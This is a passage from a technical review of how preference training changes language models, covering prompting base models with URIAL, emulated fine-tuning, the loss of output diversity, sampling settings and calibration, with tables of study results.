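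Lin and colleagues built such a prompt, which they call URIAL. It contains general instructions and three fixed examples of questions with good replies. Each reply acknowledges the question, gives some background, lists the details, and ends with a friendly summary and any safety warnings. On 1,000 varied instructions, the base Llama 2 70B with this prompt matched or surpassed its chat version, which was trained with SFT and RLHF. The base Mistral 7B with the prompt also matched or surpassed Mistral-Instruct.

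Both are strong base models. The prompt left a clearer gap when *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) tested it on Llama 2 7B with two sets of open-ended questions. One set had 434 questions on disputed matters, such as whether a trait can be inherited, and the other had 50 requests for information or advice. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5.

| Questions | Model | Helpfulness | Factuality | Depth |
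|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed matters | Base | 2.21 | 2.30 | 1.49 |
| | Base with URIAL | 4.00 | 3.64 | 3.18 |
| | Chat | 4.78 | 4.26 | 4.48 |
| Information and advice | Base | 3.08 | 3.43 | 2.36 |
| | Base with URIAL | 4.34 | 4.56 | 3.46 |
| | Chat | 4.94 | 4.62 | 4.72 |

The prompt closed about 70% of the gap in helpfulness on both sets, but only about half of the gap in depth. The prompted model's replies were also about half as long as the chat model's. On requests for information and advice, the prompted model nearly matched the chat model on factuality. However, GPT-4 rated factuality by its impression of each reply and did not check each claim, so the rating is a poor measure of how many false statements remained.

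Preference training is still useful when a prompt can achieve the same result, because someone has to know what to put in the prompt. Lin and colleagues wrote their examples after noticing that people liked the structure and politeness of replies from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had already been through preference training. A base model can copy that style from three examples, but it took human comparisons to find out which style people wanted.

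### Recovering a trained model's answers from its base model

A prompted model could score well while writing quite different answers from the trained model's. Lake and colleagues tested whether a base model could reproduce the trained model's responses, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. They also argue that much of the apparent loss of variety after training reflects fuller answers.

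The researchers reduced each response to its set of distinct word stems, leaving out common words, and divided the number of stems that two responses shared by the number that appeared in either. Two responses with 100 stems each that share 50 would score 50/150, or 0.33. They compared each response from the trained model with five samples from the base model and kept the highest score. For comparison, they also measured how similar the trained model's responses to the same question were to one another.

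They then made the prompts more informative. Replacing the human-written replies in the examples with replies from the trained model brought the base model's replies closer to the trained model's. Picking examples similar to the question helped further. The best prompts also included a short summary, written by GPT-4, of the response that the base model was supposed to match. With these, Llama 2 scored 0.33 on information and advice, against 0.34 for the chat model's similarity to itself. On disputed matters, it scored 0.31, against 0.36 for the chat model.

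Lake and colleagues conclude that base models can already produce what trained models write. They reason that if a prompt can consistently bring out a behaviour, the model was already capable of it. This supports the reweighting account, in which the trained model's responses are already among those the base model might write.

The result is weaker than it looks because the summary gives the base model the main points of an answer, and writing them up is easier than choosing them. The comparison also favours the base model, because its score is the best of five attempts while the chat model's is an average. The overlap of word stems is a rough measure, although GPT-4 gave the best matches average scores of 1.73 and 1.40 out of 2 for content and format on small samples from the two sets. The experiment left out most coding, rewriting and summarization tasks, so it doesn't show whether prompts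 can recover what training adds there.

### Measuring the superficial part

Prompting experiments show that a behaviour is available without preference training, but not how much of the trained model's performance it accounts for. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this directly in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by restyling tokens, without changing how it works out the relations between them. To isolate it, they extracted only the shallow changes that training makes to the final choice of token and added them to an otherwise untrained model. The remaining performance gap between this model and the fully trained one measures how much depends on deeper changes.

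Superficial knowledge accounted for a significant part of the effect of training, especially in safety and in avoiding toxic language. Tasks that required reasoning or an understanding of context depended on more than superficial knowledge. This split is plausible given the token-shift results, because most of a refusal follows from its first few words, while a fixed preference for certain words is not enough to produce an argument that depends on the details of the question.

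Chen and colleagues also extracted superficial knowledge from a smaller model and used it to align a larger one. This transfer would be hard to explain if training had mostly taught the smaller model new facts or skills.

### Adding a small model's tuning to a large model

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a related method in 2023, called emulated fine-tuning. It combines a large base model with the effect of training on a small one, and does so while the text is being written. For each possible next token, the software computes

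$$\tilde{\pi}(y_t)\;\propto\;\pi^{\text{large}}_{\text{base}}(y_t)\times\frac{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{tuned}}(y_t)}{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{base}}(y_t)}$$

and rescales the results to add up to one. The fraction records how much training raised or lowered each token in the small model. This is the reweighting formula again, since at the best solution the ratio of trained to reference probability equals exp(reward/β), up to a constant. The small pair of models supplies an estimate of the reward, and the large base model takes the place of the reference model.

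Suppose training raised the probability that the small model begins a reply with "Here" from 5% to 50%. That token gets a factor of 10, and all other tokens together get a factor of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. If the large base model begins with "Here" 10% of the time, the combination does so about 68% of the time, largely because of the small model's training. Suppose the reply later reaches a birth year, and the small model gives the correct year a probability of 40% both before and after training. The factor is then 1, so if the large base model gives the correct year a probability of 70%, the combination does too, and the fact comes from the large model's pretraining.

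Mitchell and colleagues used the method to vary the scale of pretraining and fine-tuning separately. More pretraining tended to make responses more factual, and more fine-tuning tended to make them more helpful. That matches the token-shift results, in which the base model already ranked most factual words first.

The method has limits as a test of the hypothesis. It runs three models for every token, and they must share a vocabulary. It also reweights one token at a time, whereas the exact solution weighs each token by how good the whole response is likely to be. If the small tuned model went through SFT and then RLHF, the fraction combines the effects of both.

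### What "superficial" leaves out

Lambert argues that style is part of the substance of an answer rather than a minor matter. A list of steps in the right order can be useful when the same facts scattered through a long paragraph are not. Users and the raters who supply comparisons judge presentation as well as accuracy. On this view, a change in style can be the whole purpose of the training, even if it is superficial in the sense that it occurs at the surface of the text.

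The argument also matters for hallucination. Whether a reply states a birth year, adds "probably" or says the answer is unknown depends on tokens that Lin and colleagues might class as stylistic. All three replies can come from the same underlying probabilities for the year. A user who reads "1912" will act differently from one who reads "probably 1912", even if the model is right equally often. So preference training can leave factual knowledge almost unchanged and still cause people to be misled more or less often.

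What a model can do also differs from what it usually does. With enough prompting and sampling, a base model may produce an excellent answer once in 50 attempts. Training that raises the chance from 2% to 90% adds nothing on the strict reading of the hypothesis, because the answer was already possible. But it makes a user who asks only once far more likely to get that answer.

### Whether RLVR adds new abilities

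Researchers also dispute this question for RLVR, where it is easier to study because a program can check the answers. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RLVR does not give models new reasoning abilities. They gave base and trained models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if at least one attempt reached the right answer. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts.

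*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes this as a redistribution of existing abilities and applies the idea to safety training. On that view, safety training makes the model more likely to produce refusals it could already write, but the model can still write harmful text and may do so when a prompt differs from those in training.

How to interpret pass@k depends on how the model reached its right answers. A base model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts will solve it at least once in 128 attempts about 92% of the time, but so will a model that picks at random from 50 plausible answers. Wen and colleagues objected in 2025 that a base model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they required the reasoning to be correct as well, the models trained with RLVR kept an advantage even over many attempts. The mix of losses and gains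 that Wu and colleagues found (see the previous section) does not completely fit either position.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a proof needs 200 steps and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises the rate to 99% per step, the model succeeds about 13% of the time. This can be called reweighting, because the base model could already do every step, or a new ability, because nobody could in practice have obtained the proof by sampling from the base model. Reweighting can therefore improve performance on long tasks more than the phrase "existing abilities" suggests.

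Evidence from RLVR applies only partly to preference training, because an automatic check can reward a correct answer even when a human rater would not recognize it as correct.

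## Why do trained models give less varied answers, and can sampling settings restore the variety?

An assistant model that is asked for the same short poem several times often writes nearly the same poem, while the base model it was built from writes quite different ones. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) prints five poems about coffee by one assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B. Three begin "Rich aroma fills the air" and the other two begin "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". The base model's five poems all begin differently.

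When a question has one right answer, less variety mostly means fewer errors. But users may want variety when they ask for a poem, a list of suggestions or an answer to a disputed question.

### How much variety disappears at each stage

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, separated the training stages early on. Kirk and colleagues compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-n sampling on tasks that included summarization. SFT reduced variety less than RLHF did, as Lake and colleagues summarize the result. RLHF narrowed both the responses to a single prompt and the responses across different prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

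West and Potts tested models on tasks that require unpredictable answers. In one, they asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each model. The base Llama 3.1 models favoured 7 slightly. The four assistant versions favoured it strongly, and their answers were at least about ten times further from an even spread than the base models' answers. Of the four, the version with only SFT was closest to even.

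They also had the models play 500 games of rock paper scissors and a similar game in which the model hides and an opponent searches one spot. The opponent could see the probabilities of the model's next move and chose the best reply, so the model lost points if it was predictable. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the 70-billion-parameter models. The trained versions come from Tülu 3, whose developers released a model from each training stage.

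| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| After SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| After SFT and DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| After SFT, DPO and RLVR | −33.6 | −33.6 |

DPO therefore caused a clear further loss of variety, about 13 points in one game and 36 in the other. RLVR changed little after that.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they asked the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models to continue poems. They turned each response into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how much the vectors differed, with 100% as the maximum. The base model scored 45.4%, the SFT model 20.8% and the DPO model 10.8%. SFT reduced variety more, and DPO then roughly halved what was left.

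How much variety is lost in SFT and how much in DPO depends on the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared two versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, with 16 responses to each prompt. The Think version, which was trained on reasoning written by two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety in SFT and only 4% more in DPO. The Instruct version, whose SFT data came from more sources, lost 38% in SFT and 23% in DPO. Both finished with just over a third of the original variety. DPO seems to remove more variety when SFT has left more, although the comparison is imperfect because SFT for the Instruct version started from the Think SFT model.

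The Olmo models lost variety in meaning rather than in wording. On story prompts, the Think version's score for variety in word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### How raters' taste could sharpen the probabilities

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the loss to the people who compare responses. Psychologists have found that people like familiar, easily processed text and tend to judge it more truthful. If raters share this taste, the reward will include a bonus for text that was already probable:

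$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+r_{\text{true}}(x,y)$$

Here r_true is the real quality of the response and α is the strength of the taste for familiar text. Zhang and colleagues also add a noise term, but it is the same for every response to a prompt and therefore cancels out. The best solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β). The bonus contributes a factor of exp(α log π_ref/β), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. The result is

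$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model produces three equally good jokes about coffee with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If α/β is 1, training squares these probabilities and rescales them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If β is a third as large, α/β is 3 and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Because the jokes are equally good, the shift comes entirely from the preference for familiar text.

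To test whether raters have this taste, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, but the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

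This is good evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence about its size. Correctness is only one part of quality, and a clearly written response may be both more probable and more helpful. The estimate also used the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole response. For responses of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent would then be only 1.03. This is far milder than squaring the probabilities, but it could still matter over a long response. If one response were 50 nats more probable than another, its odds relative to the other would rise about fourfold.

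### Removing poor answers and merging several into one

Lake and colleagues argue that much of the loss of variety is harmless. They drew five responses to each question from Llama 2 7B and from its chat version, which had been through SFT and RLHF. The chat model was much more repetitive, as measured by the average word overlap between two responses from the same model. Overlap rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model on disputed questions, and from 0.11 to 0.34 on requests for information and advice.

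But its replies were also about eleven times as long on the disputed questions and nearly four times as long on the others. Lake and colleagues asked GPT-4 how helpful each base response was and whether a reply from the chat model covered everything in it. The base responses with the most content missing from the chat model's reply were mostly unhelpful. The helpful ones tended to make points that the chat model also made.

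They also sorted the answers to disputed questions by the position taken. The base model usually answered yes or no, so five samples could give a user both sides. The chat model far more often presented both sides in one reply, and its other replies to the same question were similar. Someone who reads a single reply therefore sees more views from the chat model than from the base model, even though the chat model's replies vary less.

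Some of this narrowing occurs without further training, just from putting the model into the role of an assistant. When the researchers gave the base model the URIAL prompt described in the previous section, overlap rose to 0.23 on disputed questions and 0.24 on the others, a third to a half of the way to the chat model.

### Which explanation fits which evidence

If training only removed poor answers and combined the rest, good answers that cannot be combined should keep their relative odds. If raters' preference for familiar answers sharpens the probabilities, the most familiar of those good answers should become more likely and the others less likely.

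Asking for a random number from 0 to 10 is a useful test because every answer is equally correct and a single number can't combine several views. Lake and colleagues' explanation therefore cannot account for the extra 7s. The increase is consistent with sharpening, because the base model already favoured 7.

Results for poems also fit the idea that raters' taste matters. In West and Potts's poetry contests, human judges rated the base model's poem the most original on all four topics, but never the most pleasant. Their overall preference correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) and was almost unrelated to originality (−0.08), so training on such preferences would favour pleasant poems.

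For tasks with checkable answers, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured variety among all responses and among correct ones only. If the loss of variety came entirely from removing errors, the correct responses would be as varied as before. About 83% of the loss remained among correct responses on a test of following precise instructions, and 57% to 64% remained on mathematics. The figure was below 10% on one set of programming problems, although a separate comparison of program structure found that correct programs had become more alike. The loss therefore comes partly from removing errors and partly from correct responses becoming more alike, in proportions that depend on the task.

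Neither human taste nor sharpening explains the whole loss of variety. Much of the loss happens during SFT, before any rater compares two responses. For the Think version of Olmo 3, the likely cause is that only two models wrote the training text. A GPT model judged some of the DPO pairs for the Instruct version, so human taste cannot fully explain the loss there either, unless the GPT model shares that taste. DPO also slightly increased variety on a few mathematics and coding tasks, which sharpening alone would not do.

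### What temperature and top-p can undo

The sharpening formula resembles a temperature setting. Squaring all the probabilities has the same effect as τ = 0.5, so τ = 2 would reverse it exactly if the temperature applied to whole responses. Software applies temperature to one token at a time, so the reversal is not exact.

The difference can be small. Suppose the model can write only these three jokes, and the first two begin with "Why" while the third begins with "I". Applying τ = 2 at every token changes the squared probabilities to about 0.47, 0.28 and 0.26, close to the original 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

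Even an exact reversal has a cost, because it also weakens the effect of real quality. Flattening the whole distribution by the exponent 1 + α/β leaves

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If α and β are both 0.5, training multiplied the odds of a response that is one point better by a factor of 7.4. Flattening the distribution with a higher temperature reduces that factor to 2.7. Temperature therefore can't restore jokes that lost probability for being unfamiliar without also restoring jokes that lost it for being bad.

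Real models also have thousands of unsuitable tokens at each position. Suppose a model gives one suitable token a probability of 99% and spreads the other 1% evenly over 10,000 unsuitable ones. At τ = 1.5, the unsuitable tokens together get about 50%, and at τ = 2 about 91%. A top-p limit of 0.95 does not solve this. If the software applies the limit before the temperature, only the suitable token remains, so that position has no variety. If it applies the limit afterwards, most of the unsuitable tokens remain too. Top-p can only remove options, so it never restores one that training has made rare.

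West and Potts tested temperature on the random-number task. For each 8-billion-parameter assistant, they tried settings from 1 to 3 and took the lowest at which the next token was at least as unpredictable as the base model's. The assistants' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the added randomness went to tokens that were not valid answers. Each answer is only a number, so it hardly matters here whether temperature is applied to each token or to the whole response. A suitable temperature would therefore have restored the base model's probabilities if training had only sharpened them, so training must have changed them in other ways as well.

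*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* also reports that changing the sampling settings or the prompt was not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code. In the Olmo study, stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning before they answered lowered accuracy on hard tasks and left the final answers almost as uniform as before.

### The trade-off between probability and quality

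Sampling settings also affect quality, and not always in the expected direction. Tan and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with RLHF. They sampled 2,000 responses under each of 25 combinations of temperature and truncation rule, and recorded each response's reward and its log-probability under the model before RLHF.

More probable individual responses tended to have higher rewards (a rank correlation of 0.38), but the relation reversed for averages over large samples (a correlation of −0.93), as the reweighting formula predicts. With β at 0.5, a sample whose average reward is one point higher should have an average log-probability about 2 nats lower under the earlier model.

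In the experiment, higher temperatures moved samples towards lower probability and higher reward. Truncation at τ = 1 moved them towards higher probability and lower reward, because it favours text that was already common before RLHF. A user who chooses a low temperature to be safe may therefore undo a little of the gain from preference training.

This result is limited because the reward came from a reward model rather than from people, and the highest temperature tested was 1.5. The correlation of −0.93 was calculated from 50,000 averages, but the researchers resampled these from only 25 sets of responses, so it mainly shows how those 25 settings compare. The trade-off must also fail at a high enough temperature, because random tokens are both improbable and useless.

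### Asking for several answers at once

Changing the request can recover more variety than changing the sampling settings. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, a method they call verbalized sampling. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but when asked for a distribution it gives a typical distribution, which may resemble the one it learned in pretraining.

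With the Tülu 3 model after DPO, this method kept about 67% of the base model's variety in poems, compared with 24% when asking for one poem at a time. On 40 questions with many valid answers, such as naming a US state, the method also produced more of the valid ones, and nearly all its answers were still correct. It worked at every temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 and combined well with higher temperatures. Its simplest form somewhat lowered writing quality, mostly in smaller models.

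So the trained model can still write many of the answers it rarely gives. This supports Lake and colleagues' claim that training leaves the base model's useful content available, but a user who asks once or repeats the same request will not see most of that content.

The added variety may not come from asking for probabilities. When people rated how different pairs of jokes were on a scale from 1 to 4, jokes from single requests scored 1.83, those from a plain request for a list scored 2.93, and those from verbalized sampling scored 3.01. For poems the list helped less, with scores of 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared list requests with and without probabilities on simple questions with many answers. With up to 50 answers allowed, asking for probabilities raised Llama 8B's coverage from 88.6% to 89.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 89.8%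 to 84.3%.

Asking for a list gives more varied answers than repeating a request, because the model can see its earlier answers and avoid them. When West and Potts asked assistants for ten random numbers from 0 to 10 in a row, the numbers were much more evenly distributed overall than in separate requests, but the most common result was a sequence with no repeats. A truly random sequence of this kind has no repeats about once in 650 attempts, and the base model's sequences had repeats about as often as random ones. A list from an assistant is therefore a good way to find out which answers are possible, but how often an answer appears in the list is weak evidence of the probability the model assigns to it.

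## Does a trained model still know how likely it is to be right?

Preference training often moves probability towards a few favoured answers. A model that once split its answers between two birth years may now give the same year almost every time. If its answers are right no more often than before, the model's probabilities have become a worse guide to its accuracy.

Besides token probabilities and stated confidence, researchers measure how often a model repeats an answer over many samples. Training can affect these three measures differently.

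### Early measurements

Multiple-choice questions make calibration easy to measure, because a single token such as "B" is the whole answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large base models were well calibrated on such questions when they were suitably formatted. An RLHF model was overconfident, but a higher temperature largely corrected this, which suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities.

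OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) shows a similar change on a subset of MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 for the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training, or from under 1 percentage point to about 7. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from RLHF.

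### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

A model's confidence is harder to measure on open questions because its probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris".

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer. They drew 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped those that gave the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is right. If 35 of the 50 responses name Paris, the confidence is 70%.

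They ran more than 650 such experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. TriviaQA and SimpleQA tested factual knowledge, and GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and the harder OpenMathInstruct tested mathematics. Each prompt included five examples in the desired style.

| Style of answer | Base models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| A single word, phrase or number | Nearly all well calibrated | Often overconfident |
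| A full sentence | Nearly all well calibrated | Often overconfident |
| Step by step (mathematics only) | Underconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

Base models with under a billion parameters and much larger base models were about equally well calibrated. A small model makes more errors, but its answers also vary more from sample to sample, so its confidence is lower.

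The instruct models had been through several training stages. To separate the effects of these stages, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, the base model after SFT, and the SFT model after DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is the study's most direct evidence that preference training harms calibration, although it comes from a single series of models.

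### Why next-token training corrects miscalibration

Base models can be calibrated about the meanings of their answers even though nobody trains them to be. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by showing that a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss with a simple adjustment.

Take all the questions on which a model gives its top answer a confidence of c, and suppose that this answer is right in a share a of them. Now multiply the probability of every phrasing of the top answer by eˢ, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The average loss on these questions changes by

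$$\Delta L(s)=\log\left(1-c+c\,e^{s}\right)-a\,s$$

At s = 0, the slope of this function is c − a. A slightly negative s therefore lowers the loss if the model is overconfident (c > a), and a slightly positive s lowers it if the model is underconfident (c < a). If c equals a, neither adjustment lowers the loss.

For example, suppose the model is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time. The best adjustment multiplies the probability of the top answer by about 0.64 before rescaling, which brings the confidence down to 60% and lowers the loss by about 0.023 per question. The researchers prove in general that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence would lower its loss.

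Nakkiran and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that pretraining finds whichever of these adjustments the network can easily learn. They support this assumption by proving weaker statements. An adjustment to the final answer has to begin with the first token, before the model has written anything. The network must therefore be able to predict, from the question alone, how often it will give each answer, but not which answer is right.

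The experiment used GSM8K and five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model. Each model received a small set of extra trainable parameters, which were trained to produce, directly from the question, the final answers the model would normally give. Where this worked well, the original model also tended to be well calibrated. The test covered 15 combinations of model size and answer style, all within one model family.

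The theory also requires the test questions to resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Next-token training matches the model's confidence to what the text is likely to contain, even where the text is wrong. If most web pages repeat a myth, a model that predicts those pages well will be confident in the myth.

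### Why a reward gives no such guarantee

The argument depends on the next-token loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. Even a perfectly accurate reward doesn't have this property.

Suppose a model faces many questions on which its first candidate answer is right 60% of the time and its second is right 40% of the time, and it has no way to tell these questions apart. The next-token loss is lowest when the model gives the first candidate a probability of 60%. Now suppose that training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives the first candidate with probability q, its average reward is

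$$0.6\,q+0.4\,(1-q)=0.4+0.2\,q$$

Expected reward is highest at q = 1, where the model always gives the answer that is more likely to be right. A KL penalty limits how far training moves q toward 1 but does not prevent the shift. With β at 0.1 and a calibrated reference model, the best q for an answer that is right 60% of the time is about 92%.

The training has made the model right more often. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and the other has a 40% chance, a model that samples them at those rates is right 52% of the time, and a model that always gives the first is right 60% of the time. The reward is therefore higher for always giving the likelier answer, but the model's probabilities then no longer show how uncertain that answer is.

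The raters' preference for familiar text, described in the previous section, can add to the problem. If it squares the probabilities, a split of 60% and 40% becomes 69% and 31% after rescaling to sum to 100%, even though the first answer is no more likely to be right than before.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that when RLVR concentrates the probability on one correct response, the resulting certainty carries over to new questions that the model gets wrong. The reward permits this concentration but doesn't require it, because several correct responses can earn the same reward.

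### Step-by-step answers in mathematics

Base models lose their good calibration when they work through a problem before answering. Suppose a model writes 50 solutions to each problem, of which 30 reach the right answer and 20 reach various wrong ones. The right answer is always the most common, so the model counts as right every time, but its confidence is only 60%.

The theory predicts that this gap can persist. To close it, the network would have to favour the right answer from the first token, but it usually cannot predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. The same base models were well calibrated on the same mathematics when they had to answer immediately.

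Ma and colleagues report that every "base model" they tested on two sets of competition problems was severely miscalibrated, with an ECE above 0.3, mainly because of overconfidence. This would contradict the findings above if "base" meant only pretrained, but in their training experiments it means the model before their own reinforcement learning. That model, Qwen3-8B with its extended reasoning switched off, appears to be the released instruct model, since the pretrained version has a separate name.

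They also measured confidence differently, from the token probabilities of a single response. After writing out a faulty calculation, a model may assign a probability near 1 to the result that follows from it, even if another attempt would have reached a different one. Unlike the probability of one finished answer, sampling 50 solutions captures that variation.

The experiment is more useful for measuring what RLVR adds to a model that is already overconfident. The token-probability results below are averages over five sets of competition and exam problems.

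| Measure | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Calibration error where confidence exceeds accuracy | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

ECE improved, mainly because accuracy rose towards the model's already high confidence. The third row covers only groups of answers in which the model was overconfident. This figure could never exceed the ECE under the formula that Ma and colleagues print, so they presumably averaged over the answers in those groups alone. If so, the overconfident answers became more overconfident.

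AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After RLVR, AUROC was slightly lower when confidence was measured by token probabilities. It fell from 0.609 to 0.532 when the model stated its confidence in words, so the stated confidence then did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Confident errors at each training stage

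An error made with high confidence does more harm than a hesitant one, because a system that sends only doubtful answers to a person for review will not catch it. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) counted these errors in base and instruct models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 22,267 factual questions. Just over half of the questions came from PopQA, which includes many about obscure people and works, and the rest from TriviaQA.

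The models answered with greedy decoding. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, the researchers defined confidence as the geometric mean

$$\bar p=\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T\right)^{1/T}$$

and called an answer confident if this was at least 0.95. In five pairs of models, the instruct version made between 10 and 35 times as many confident errors as its base model.

The Tülu 3 series, built on Llama 3.1 8B, shows how this changed at each stage. The first two columns of figures below are percentages of all questions.

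| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong answers as a share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

With DPO, confident errors rose more than thirteenfold, from 63 to 852. Confident right answers also became almost four times as common, so much of the rise in errors comes from the model being confident more often. The share of confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled. About 17% of the net additional confident answers were wrong.

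These figures may exaggerate the model's overconfidence, because the geometric mean overstates its confidence in a whole answer. If each of three tokens has a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.86. A calibrated model could then be wrong 14% of the time, rather than the maximum of 5% that 95% confidence implies. The trend across stages is therefore better evidence than any single percentage. Answer length is unlikely to explain the trend, because average lengths stayed between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens throughout.

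Answer length mattered much more in a second series, based on Mistral 7B. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model answered in sentences of about ten tokens or more, and ordinary choices of wording pulled the geometric mean below 0.95. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 versus 1,341).

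They also ran DPO on an instruct version of Mistral 7B for ten passes over the same data. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. This fits the earlier observation that the DPO loss keeps decreasing however wide the gap between two responses becomes. But their training set apparently had only 3,000 comparisons, and ten passes over so few is much more repetition than usual.

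The preprint's tables conflict, so its exact numbers may be unreliable. In the main results, accuracy falls after tuning in all five pairs, for example from 55.3% to 45.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. In a breakdown by question set of what should be the same results, accuracy rises for every model. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rises from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA. The Llama 3.1 8B base model has 38 confident errors in one table, 23 in another and 63 in a third. In all of these tables, wrong answers make up a larger share of confident answers after tuning, so the direction of that change is more certain than its size.

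### Can supervised fine-tuning cause overconfidence?

In the Tülu 3 series, confident errors quadrupled during SFT. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives some reason to expect good calibration instead, because SFT uses the next-token loss. Huang and colleagues blame the loss itself, which they say penalizes spread-out probabilities. That explanation cannot be right in general, because when an answer is right 60% of the time, the loss is lowest at a probability of 60% and higher at 95%.

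The two findings can be reconciled in several ways. The theory concerns questions like those in the training data, and SFT data is much narrower than pretraining data. A model could be calibrated about the conversations it learned from and still be overconfident about an obscure film director. The theory also assumes a low loss on new examples. Training several times on the same conversations can lower the loss on those conversations but raise it on others, and then the theory's guarantee no longer applies.

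Some of the increase may also come from the way Huang and colleagues measured confidence. Suppose a base model is 97% sure that the answer is Paris, but begins with "Paris" only 80% of the time and with "The" or "It's" otherwise. If SFT teaches it to give only the name, the probability of "Paris" rises to 97% and the answer counts as confident, even though the model is no surer of the fact than before. Grouping answers by meaning avoids this problem, which may be why the SFT model looked better in the experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues.

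Even if this last explanation is right, SFT could still harm calibration in some cases. Zhu and colleagues concluded in 2023 that instruction tuning and the use of synthetic data were the main causes of miscalibration. The effect of SFT probably depends on the training examples, but no study here varies only the SFT data.

### How much comes from the chat format

Instruct models normally receive questions in a chat format, which marks each piece of text as coming from the user or the assistant. To test whether this format causes the confident errors, Huang and colleagues also prompted instruct models without it.

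| Model | Base model | Instruct model, chat format | Instruct model, plain prompt | Share of the increase that remains with the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

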